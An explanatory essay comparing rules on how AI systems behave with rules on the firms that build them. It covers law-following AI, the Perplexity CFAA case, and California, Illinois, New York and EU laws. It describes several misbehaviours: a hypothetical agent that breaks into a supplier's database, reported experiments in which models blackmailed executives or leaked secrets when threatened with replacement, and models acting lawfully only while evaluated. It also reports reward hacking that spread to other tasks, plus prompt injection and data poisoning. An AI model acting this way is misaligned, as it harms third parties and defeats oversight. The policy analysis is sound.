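# Regulating how deployed AI systems behave versus regulating the firms that build them

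## What can be regulated: the system's behaviour, its use, the model or the firm

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, technical standards and the agencies that apply them. Some rules forbid an AI system from doing certain things once it is running, whoever made it. Others bind the companies that build AI, which may have to publish safety plans, admit auditors or, in the most demanding proposals, obtain a licence. Road traffic law contains both kinds of rule, since it limits how fast cars may go and sets braking standards that manufacturers must meet when they build them.

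*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the usual debate as a choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses, and proposes the firm as another target. A rule can also directly target a fourth thing, the system's behaviour. Much confusion in AI policy comes from treating behaviour and use as the same thing.

### Who builds, adapts and uses an AI system

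Suppose a furniture maker tells an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to act towards a goal with little human supervision, to find the lowest price for oak. The agent comes across the login page of a timber supplier's private database, works out a password, reads the prices the supplier gives its favoured customers, and uses them to bargain. Nobody had told the agent to break in or forbidden it to do so.

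At least four parties are involved. The developer trained the model, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines narrowly as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and their architecture. The deployer, a software company, turned the model into a purchasing agent by giving it a web browser and the power to place orders. The model and the added software together make up the AI system. The furniture maker is the user. The timber supplier is an affected third party, which *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls a "recipient". Real chains are often longer, with several deployers working in sequence or in parallel. The terms also vary. The AI Act, the European Union's general AI statute of 2024, calls the developer of a system its "provider" and the user its "deployer".

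No single party fully understands both the system and how it is used. As Reed and colleagues describe it, developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users understand their own business best but may not know about weaknesses that developers or deployers have already found. In the oak case, the developer may have seen its model get round obstacles in tests, and the software company knows that the agent can type into login pages. The furniture maker knows only that it asked for a low price, and the supplier controls only its own passwords and access logs.

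Where controls should apply depends on the risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data is easier to curb once, in the model, than separately in every product built on it. But some risks appear only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting, so the developer cannot fully address them in advance. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that building systems from modules can also lead each party to take responsibility only for its own component.

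### The four targets

A conduct rule, such as "an agent must not enter a computer system without permission", says what an AI system must or must not do in operation, whoever built it. Use-based regulation attaches duties to a purpose or sector, such as hiring or lending. These duties fall mainly on the firms that use AI for that purpose or in that sector. For example, a bank might have to write an impact assessment before using AI in lending. Model-based regulation imposes duties when a model has some feature, most often a large amount of training computation. Entity-based regulation imposes them when a firm has some feature, such as high research spending. Both usually place their duties on the firm that builds the AI, and all such duties can be called "developer regulation".

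Conduct rules and use-based rules both apply to AI that is already in use, but they differ in what counts as a breach. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans without having written the required assessment has broken the use-based rule, even if every decision was fair. If its system rejects applicants because of their race, the bank has broken a conduct rule against discrimination, no matter how good its paperwork is.

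Dean Ball illustrated this distinction in a 2024 Hyperdimensional post, *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. That day, OpenAI had shown its new model, GPT-4o, guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera. The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but a teacher who reads a pupil's face breaks no law. Ball, who prefers conduct rules, saw no obvious reason why an act that is lawful for a person should be unlawful for ChatGPT. However, software can read every face in a school all day, which no teacher can do, so the same act may not cause the same harm.

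The labels people use do not help separate these targets. *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has "use" in its title, but its argument is about conduct. It argues that the law punishes murder whatever the tool, and that lawmakers have not created a special regime for manufacturing hammers.

Use-based laws can apply very broadly in practice. In early 2025 Texas legislators considered HB 1709, a bill that would have required developers, distributors and all but the smaller business users to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition of a decision as broad enough to cover an employer who posts a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees it. The EU AI Act relies more on lists. Its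 strictest duties cover systems that are safety components of certain regulated products, or whose intended use falls in one of eight areas, including education and the administration of justice. A general-purpose agent has no obvious place on such a list. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the listed uses, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough. The duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

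### What triggers a law and what it then requires

"Model-based" and "entity-based" describe a law's trigger, the condition that brings someone under it, but do not determine the duties that follow. A legislature can combine either trigger with whatever duties it likes.

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026 uses both a model's training compute and a firm's revenue to determine which duties apply. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Much of what the act requires concerns the company as a whole. The company must keep an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers, file a statement of who owns it, and publish a framework for managing risk. California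 and New York have very similar thresholds. HB 1709 used a different combination, with the use of AI as its trigger and duties that extended to developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger for regulation on the firm rather than the model, because they expect the leading firms to change more slowly than their products. Their sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. They accept, though, that a model-based trigger with firm-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) also criticises computation thresholds, but recommends that regulators generally base regulation on applications and consequences, and use technical properties to set the level of scrutiny only in narrow circumstances.

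### Developer duties, from disclosure to licence

The lightest duty on a developer is to disclose to the public or an agency what risks it has found and how it handles them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under the Illinois act, a large developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

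Disclosure alone leaves the public with only the firm's own account. An audit adds an outside check of whether the firm meets a standard, but legislators have disagreed about whether to require one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the New York and California bills both required outside evaluation at some stage but lost the requirement before they were signed. Illinois kept it, and large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028.

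Under a duty of care, a developer must take reasonable precautions against harm or risk a claim for damages. California's SB 1047 would have created or spelled out such a duty for disasters with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Such precautions can still fail to prevent harm. Reed and colleagues contrast the duty of care with duties to achieve an outcome, as in European data protection law, where the reason for a failure is in theory irrelevant. When a Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected this defence.

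A licence is permission that a firm must hold before it acts. Most British financial firms need authorisation before they offer services. Nuclear plants, which Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the far end of the range of regulatory models for AI, operate under site-specific licences and continuous inspection. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but the three states that have since legislated require much less.

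Lawyers call a measure ex ante if it operates before any harm occurs (permits, tests, standards) and ex post if it operates afterwards (fines, lawsuits, recalls). Licences are ex ante and conduct rules are mostly ex post, but the division is not strict. A duty of care sets a standard in advance, and a court applies it after the damage has happened. An incident report comes after an accident but may prevent another. A court can also issue an injunction to stop conduct before it occurs.

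### The purchasing agent under each kind of rule

The break-in at the timber supplier would look different to a lawmaker depending on the target.

| Target | What the rule might require | Of whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | No entry into a computer system without permission | Whichever person the law treats as having entered | After the break-in, through a lawsuit or prosecution |
| Use | A written assessment of the risks of automated purchasing | The furniture maker, perhaps also the software company | Before the agent starts buying |
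| Model | Tests of whether the model can and will break into computers | The developer, if the model is above the threshold | Before release |
| Firm | A safety plan, incident reports and a yearly audit | The developer, if the firm is above the threshold | Throughout, from training to after the incident |

Existing laws cover these cells unevenly. Buying timber is not among the EU's eight areas. The European code of practice for general-purpose models is more relevant. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a provider of one of the most capable models that follows this voluntary code must assess the risk of "cyber offense" and test the model with tools attached. The theft of a price list falls far short of the catastrophic risk that the American state laws address, which in Illinois means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in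 property damage.

The conduct rule fits the event best, and it already exists in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. But a court has to find someone who did the accessing, which can be awkward, as a recent case shows. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Assistant shops on Amazon's site for its users, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. A federal appeals court vacated it on August 4. The judges reasoned that the statute "contemplates access by a person" and that the agent is "a tool, not a person", as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), so the person who accessed Amazon's computers was the user. The Harvard JOLT Digest explains that this conclusion rested partly on the Assistant's design, since it works through the browser on the user's own machine. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely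 on its maker's servers. The appeals court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Under the same reasoning, the furniture maker in the oak case would be the one who accessed the database. But the plaintiff must also show that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally, which is the first element listed in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The furniture maker had only asked for cheap oak, so the conduct rule could well forbid the act but leave nobody liable. Some advocates of conduct rules would therefore have developers design agents to refuse to break a defined set of laws, a proposal known as law-following AI.

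Few authors argue for regulating only one of the four targets. The dispute is over which kind of rule to rely on most, and for which dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that entity-based rules should not be the only ones, and note that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. In an earlier Hyperdimensional post, Ball favoured conduct rules but also called federal reporting requirements for the largest models "basically fine". A commenter who said they had written a thesis Ball criticised in that post agreed that conduct rules were better than the EU's approach, but replied that this was irrelevant if the aim was to pick out frontier labs for oversight.

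## The case for rules on how AI systems behave

The argument for conduct rules starts from the fact that a language model harms nobody until someone uses it. The same model can write an honest sales letter or a fraudulent one, and often nothing in the request shows which it is. A customer reviewing a toaster and a spammer who has never owned one may type the same sentence. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, compared the maker of a model with the maker of a web browser or a calculator, who cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. If the law made such people liable for that harm, Howard argued, only large companies with plenty of lawyers could afford to make general-purpose tools.

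Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares AI systems with people in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). Everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes people only for what they do. Stoica also has a practical objection to relying on tests before release, because a regulator would have to foresee every task users might set, every setting the system might work in and every tool it might use, including tools invented after the tests.

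The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because societies do restrict people in advance when an activity is dangerous enough. Nobody may drive or practise medicine without first passing an examination. Stoica accepts this and would keep tests before release as a baseline, adding continuous independent assessment of deployed systems. (Stoica has a stake in the matter, having co-founded several AI companies, including Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.) People also obey rules in large part because they fear punishment, and software has no such fear. A penalty can change how an AI system behaves only through a person who can alter the system or switch it off.

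Another reason to prefer conduct rules is that trained models are easy to copy. A model is a set of files, and once its developer has published them, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it at almost no extra cost. Duties on the developer then do little about copies that other people run, whereas a law against fraud applies to whoever runs them. Legislators could also build on existing law. As a16z points out, rules about how engineers build a model do not change whether a criminal who commits fraud with it is liable. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would have to pay to comply with such rules, but its point about fraud is correct.

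Howard proposed use-based regulation, covering applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Stoica instead proposes a conduct rule, under which whatever is illegal for a person stays illegal when an AI system does it or helps with it, and the law goes no further.

### Existing law and chatbot statutes

Governments can regulate how AI systems behave by applying existing law to whoever runs the system, passing new statutes on how a type of system must behave, or imposing duties on the AI agent itself.

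According to Tech Policy Press, HIPAA, the American health privacy law of 1996, predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. A clinic that wrongly discloses medical records breaks the law whether a clerk or a chatbot sent them, and Congress did not have to define artificial intelligence for the law to apply.

But Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that legislators wrote most laws with human abilities in mind and expected to enforce them only partially. An act that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when a very large number of fast AI agents do it. Some behaviour also worries people only because a machine is doing it. A friend can talk to a lonely teenager for five hours without breaking any law, but people may worry if a chatbot does the same, especially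 if it doesn't disclose that it is a machine.

California's SB 243 deals with that situation. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user over time. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images. A companion chatbot may not talk to users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to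 a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

The three-hour reminder goes beyond Stoica's boundary, because no person has a similar duty. It is also much easier to check than "reasonable measures", since a tester with a clock can see whether the reminder appears. Although SB 243 is about what a chatbot says to a child, it also places duties on the firm. The operator must publish its protocol and, from July 2027, report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often it referred users to crisis services.

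### The law-following agent and the henchman

A statute about companion chatbots does not cover an agent that buys timber, and no legislature could write a separate statute for every task an agent might perform. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose instead that the law impose duties on AI agents about as broad as those it imposes on people, and require that agents be designed to follow the law. The proposal is for future agents that could do any computer task as well as a human expert.

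It depends on a distinction between two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following agent refuses to break the law for its user, while an "AI henchman" treats the law only as a source of risk. The henchman may still behave well most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. At the timber supplier's login page, a henchman would break in if the saving on oak outweighed the risk of a lawsuit. A law-following agent would buy the oak some other way. Heavier fines might keep the henchman out of this database, but it would still break into the next one if nobody seemed likely to notice.

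O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for AI henchmen, since users lose something whenever an AI refuses a request. Criminals might prefer them to human accomplices, because an AI henchman would not testify in return for a lighter sentence and its owner might be able to erase its memory.

The strongest case for the proposal concerns government. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden for violating a constitutional right, even where the state is immune. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, because the statute applies to a "person" and the medical staff believed the forged note. Congress could close this gap by allowing suits against the government, which O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest. But damages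 would not restore the prisoner's sight. They also would not replace the protection that society gets from soldiers and officials who refuse unlawful orders, which would be lost if AI agents that obey such orders staffed the government.

### Duties without personhood, and the problem of intent

A legal person, such as a company, has both rights and duties. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the two can be separated. The law protects children and even human corpses without holding them to the duties of a competent adult. It could also recognise an entity that has duties but no rights, which they call a "legal actor". To make an AI agent a legal actor, the law would have to treat the agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it.

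Proponents justify these rules on the grounds that an AI agent can read a law, work out whether an action would break it and act accordingly. They give the same answer to the comparison with hammers. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, they argue, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. American courts have not gone this far. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated the shopping agent as a tool.

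Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, is sceptical about the technology but finds this part of the proposal practicable. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, but they have their own tax identities and separate assets, and they need a regulator's approval before they can operate. An AI agent could likewise pay fines from a dedicated fund, perhaps a computing budget held in escrow. The parallel is imperfect because a unit trust has human managers who want to avoid a fine, while fining an agent's fund would deter nothing unless someone minded losing the money.

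Intent is a harder problem, because many offences require a state of mind as well as an act. In the oak case the furniture maker never intended a break-in. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent could have intended one, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways for courts to manage without settling the question. Courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence. They could presume that an agent knows whatever someone has typed into it, and treat its instructions as evidence of its purpose. They could also read its chain of thought, the working notes that many models produce before they act. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, may one day provide more direct evidence. A legislature could instead drop the mental element for AI agents, so that a court would ask only whether the agent did the forbidden act in circumstances where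 a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm.

Dropping the mental element looks like the most workable of these. Working notes can be misleading, and Hernandez Delgado, citing Baker and colleagues (2025), warns that a model may leave out or reword the steps that determine whether its action was lawful. Intent also matters less here than in a criminal trial, which has to decide whether a person deserves punishment. The timber supplier mainly wants agents to stay out of its database. A reasonable buyer who had worked out somebody else's password would know not to use it, so under such a rule the agent broke the law, whatever its mental state, if it had one.

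### What the proposal requires before deployment

An AI agent cannot be imprisoned and usually has no money to pay a fine, so a legal duty placed on it has to be enforced some other way. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on designing the agent well, so that it would refuse to break the law, much as a speed bump slows drivers without a police officer or trial.

They are most confident about rules for government posts in which a lawless agent could endanger life or liberty. An agent would need a minimum score on an evaluation of how well it follows the law before anyone could get permission to deploy it there. They are unsure about private firms, because an approval system like the one for medicines could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. Under lighter options, developers would disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so, or write plans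 for managing the risk. Penalties after the event would remain, and a person induced by a lawless agent to sign a bad contract might be able to cancel it.

They do not demand perfect obedience to every law. Murder and breaches of the constitution matter far more than jaywalking, and an agent may sometimes act when it is unclear whether its action is legal.

These requirements fall on people. One sample rule in *Law-Following AI* would require anyone developing an agent to take reasonable care that it is law-following, and others would cover those who possess, deploy or use one that is not. The proposal starts from the agent's conduct, but it would place a design duty on the developer and, in some settings, require a test before deployment. Ordinary developer regulation could include both. The difference is that the developer would have to meet the standard set by the general law rather than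 by a safety plan the firm wrote itself.

O'Keefe and colleagues see a political advantage in basing rules for AI behavior on law. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused AI companies of building their employees' politics into their products. Laws, by contrast, come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

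### Vague, conflicting and unjust laws

Hernandez Delgado doubts that replacing values with law avoids as much difficulty as this suggests. An agent that follows only the letter of a rule may get around its purpose. For example, an agent that must not enter a supplier's database without permission might bury a grant of permission in a contract it sends the supplier to sign. To respect the rule's purpose, the agent has to judge what the rule is for, which requires the same contested moral reasoning that relying on law was supposed to avoid.

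Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, reply that any rules in ordinary language are ambiguous, including the principles that AI companies write for their models. Law at least has precedents, methods of interpretation and courts. An agent could also try to predict how a court would rule, as O'Keefe and colleagues discuss. It would have to ignore any chance of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. Prediction helps less with questions that are unlikely to reach a court, such as those about many of the rules that bind the executive.

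Human employees face the same uncertainty, but a widely used agent can repeat its misreading of a law everywhere, not just in one office. Correcting the error centrally is also risky. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and suggest that panels of judges might hear such cases.

Another difficulty is that countries' laws can conflict. If the furniture maker is in Ohio, the timber supplier in Quebec and the server in Ireland, at least three legal systems could apply to the purchase. Kolt and colleagues would start from the existing rules on conflict of laws, and would give agents location data and regularly updated databases of local law. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law applies. When one country requires what another forbids, better information will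 not help, and the agent must either decline the task or break one of the laws.

Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They also recognise that an agent free to choose which laws to follow would undermine the rule of law, and they mention international human rights as a possible standard for such cases. Strict compliance can cause problems in everyday situations too, since a driverless car that never broke the speed limit would not hurry for a passenger having a heart attack. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with the law as a lower bound for safe behaviour, not as a substitute for regulating the people who build and use AI.

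### How well AI systems keep to rules

All of this assumes that developers can make an agent follow the law reliably. Models are fairly good at refusing openly unlawful requests. Hernandez Delgado reports that Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts designed to get them to violate the laws of war, and that most of the models refused more than 90% of the time. But the legal questions an agent meets in its work are seldom so obvious.

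*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary office work by asking 11 models to choose a picture for a commercial website, merchandise or an investor presentation. Half of the 200 photographs were in the public domain and half belonged to a stock agency. The two sets looked alike, so an agent had to open a photograph's copyright notice to tell them apart. When the instructions did not mention copyright, the models chose a protected picture in 38% to 50% of runs, compared with about 50% for random picking. When the instructions told them to respect copyright, the rate fell to between 10% and 25%. Human volunteers chose a protected picture about 36% of the time without a reminder, only slightly less often than the best models, but almost never when reminded.

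Most of this looks like carelessness. The researchers examined 100 of the violations, and in about 45 the agent had never opened the copyright notice. In some others it had read the notice but reasoned that a file in the project folder must already have a licence, which a human designer might also assume. When a hurried user told the models not to worry about licences, all seven proprietary models chose protected pictures less often than under the neutral instructions, while the four models with published weights did so more often, in up to 67% of runs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Still, the results show that an agent able to follow a law can fail to check whether it applies. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tested agents on harmless requests in six areas of EU law, found that they did not always comply even when given the text of the relevant regulation.

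A model that recognises a rule and breaks it anyway is more worrying. Hernandez Delgado relies here on experiments at Anthropic by Lynch and colleagues (2025), who placed 16 models in simulated companies and either threatened to replace them or gave them goals that clashed with the company's. All the major models did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking secrets, and explicit instructions not to do so only partly reduced the behaviour. The researchers designed these extreme scenarios to provoke failure, so the results do not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work. But they are evidence that writing a prohibition into an agent's instructions is not enough. Hernandez Delgado also fears "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during an evaluation and differently once oversight weakens.

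Much depends on whether training carries over to situations it did not cover. Bad habits can carry over. Hernandez Delgado describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2025), of Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained a model on data showing how to cheat at one programming task. The model's misbehaviour then rose sharply on all the later tests of misalignment, not only at that task.

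Good behaviour might spread in the same way. Alex Turner (2025) proposed filling the training data with examples of AI systems that behave well, so that these examples dominate how a model represents itself. Hernandez Delgado thinks this could make lawful behaviour more stable in law-following agents, but concedes that the idea still lacks meaningful empirical testing. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that present methods may not scale to faster and smarter systems, and that agents that help make and enforce laws could shape the rules that bind them.

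Hernandez Delgado would therefore make any approval of an agent provisional. Legal systems have police and courts because some citizens break the law. On this view, an agent that had passed its evaluation would need new tests whenever it gained new tools or more autonomy. Someone would have to monitor it in operation, and a regulator would need the power to restrict it or shut it down.

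## The case for rules on the firms that build AI

The case for regulating developers rests largely on the fact that they can learn more about their models than users can, and have more control over them. A furniture maker who sends an AI agent to buy oak cannot tell how its developer trained it to handle a login page, but the developer can find out and retrain the model if it finds something alarming. The case is strongest for frontier developers, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models.

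*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of the case. It defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could threaten public safety, for example by letting a non-expert make a new biological weapon. The definition says "could" because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it, and models can spread quickly to people who bypass the safeguards.

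Anderljung and colleagues doubted that companies would regulate themselves well enough. They proposed common safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were building. To make firms comply, a government could empower an authority to find and punish breaches, or it could license the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development too. Licensing requires the company to show that it may go ahead, whereas a regulator that can only impose fines must first find a fault. A licensing law therefore has to specify exactly which models need a licence, and they conceded that their definition of frontier models was too imprecise for that.

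Licensing also risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. A regulator of frontier AI would need people who understand the models, and many of those people work for the developers. Companies that already hold licences gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. OpenAI was itself calling for licences in 2023, which made the suspicion easy to raise. The paper's many authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. Their jobs are a reason to look closely at who writes the standards and which firms are exempt, though they do not make the argument wrong.

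### Why the firm makes a steadier target

Ball and Ramakrishnan asked what should make a developer subject to the rules, but left open how strict the rules should be. Both have defended conduct rules elsewhere, but here they focused on regulating firms because they thought rules about models and rules about uses would both miss the most serious risks at the frontier.

A law that applies only to certain models has to identify them. Most such laws use training computation, which can soon become a poor measure of how capable a model is. Defining the models by dangerous properties instead, such as a tendency to deceive, is difficult because researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Worse, if finding such a property brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for it. A company already covered because of its size doesn't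 have that reason.

Model-based rules also need a definition of a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and connect them to other software, and requiring a full safety disclosure after every small change would make little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency they have found in any of their systems. Between reports, they would disclose any decision likely to greatly increase capability or add serious risk. Nobody would have to settle whether the decision produced a new model or changed an old one.

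Their main comparison is between medicines and banks. American law regulates medicines chiefly product by product. Developing a drug takes a long time, and the process changes little from year to year. Once the manufacturer has shipped the pills, little that its head office does can make them more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Many rules on financial institutions therefore depend on features of the institution, such as its size.

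Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like the bank. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". Hundreds of millions of people may rely on one AI system while attackers keep finding new ways past its safeguards. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page to trick an agent into revealing its user's data, or plant text in the training data that makes the model misbehave much later. The developer has to keep watching for such attacks for as long as the system is running.

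The comparison works best for models that developers run on their own servers. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy, the model is more like the shipped pills.

### Risks that are not in the model

Some of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan describe come from how a developer runs its business rather than from the properties of any model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur without proper checks, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such things. A law could list the algorithms that need protection, but a foreign government might use the list to decide what to steal.

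Other dangers come from combining a model with other models, people or software. Suppose a developer's most capable agent contains no secret information about making pathogens, but a much weaker model at the same company does. Tests of each model alone might reveal little danger, even though the two could be dangerous together. A developer might also privately use a powerful model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends on the staff and other software involved as well as on the model.

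Rules on use could cover the trading, but they work badly where the user is the potential victim, because a customer has little chance of discovering that an AI system is inclined to blackmail or defraud its users. Use-based duties can also discourage businesses from trying AI at all, while duties on a few developers leave the furniture maker free to experiment. Here Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology often come more from its spread through the economy than from its invention.

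### The billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute sets a threshold of $1 billion, which a developer can meet through its spending in the previous calendar year or its planned spending in the current one. Spending on a system that only processes insurance claims would not count. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so a regulator with few technical experts could concentrate on those firms, and start-ups would have nothing to file.

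A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and banking regulators have long dealt with similar tricks by treating companies under common control as one. Because so few firms build frontier AI, a sudden reorganisation would also be easy to spot.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have less to say against the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to firms below the threshold. They accept that rules for the biggest spenders would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail anyway unless countries acted together. They recommend heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, and admit they don't have a very good answer to how the law should treat those models.

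### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has the same thresholds as the Illinois act, which are 10²⁶ training operations and, for the heavier duties, $500 million in annual revenue. Developers above both must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Frontier developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

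New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident and the same maximum penalties as the Illinois act. Neither California nor New York requires official approval of a model before its release.

The weakness of these laws is that the company decides how much to promise. A developer that publishes a demanding framework and falls short of it risks a fine, while one that publishes a vague framework may comply easily. Publication still has some value, because journalists, investors and rival companies can compare what firms have promised, and officials have a written standard to enforce.

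The EU AI Act goes further. It places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, including a duty to explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office when it expects a model still in training to cross the threshold. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

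A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. A provider that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the act, while one that refuses to sign must show compliance some other way. Signatories must examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and leave a margin for error. If the risk turns out to be too high, they must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again. The provider should deliver a report on the tests and safeguards to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, although a provider acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late.

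This comes closer to a limit on dangerous models than anything in the two state laws. But the provider judges its own model first, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that, under the code, it often need only take measures it considers "appropriate". The AI Office can later require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The code's history gives some support to the worry about capture. More than a thousand people and organisations took part over nine months, under independent chairs, but towards the end critics complained that several leading American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign and publicly opposes the code, so at least one very large company saw the rules as a burden rather than as protection from competitors.

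### Capable agents from small firms

The software company that turned a model into the oak-buying agent chose the agent's tools, but it would probably escape all these developer duties. It trained no frontier model, and its revenue may be far below $500 million. Gardhouse and colleagues credit California and New York with avoiding some of the EU's difficulties in classifying AI by its technical features, but warn that laws aimed at large developers may miss highly capable agents that smaller organisations build or deploy.

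Lower thresholds would bring more of these organisations under the law, but the compliance costs for start-ups would help entrench the large firms. A legislature cannot fully answer both complaints with one threshold. It could require safety plans and audits only from the largest developers and rely on conduct and use-based rules for everyone else. That seems reasonable for a stolen price list, since the timber supplier can sue for damages. It is much less reassuring if a small firm's agent could help somebody make a pathogen, because a lawsuit after an epidemic would come too late.

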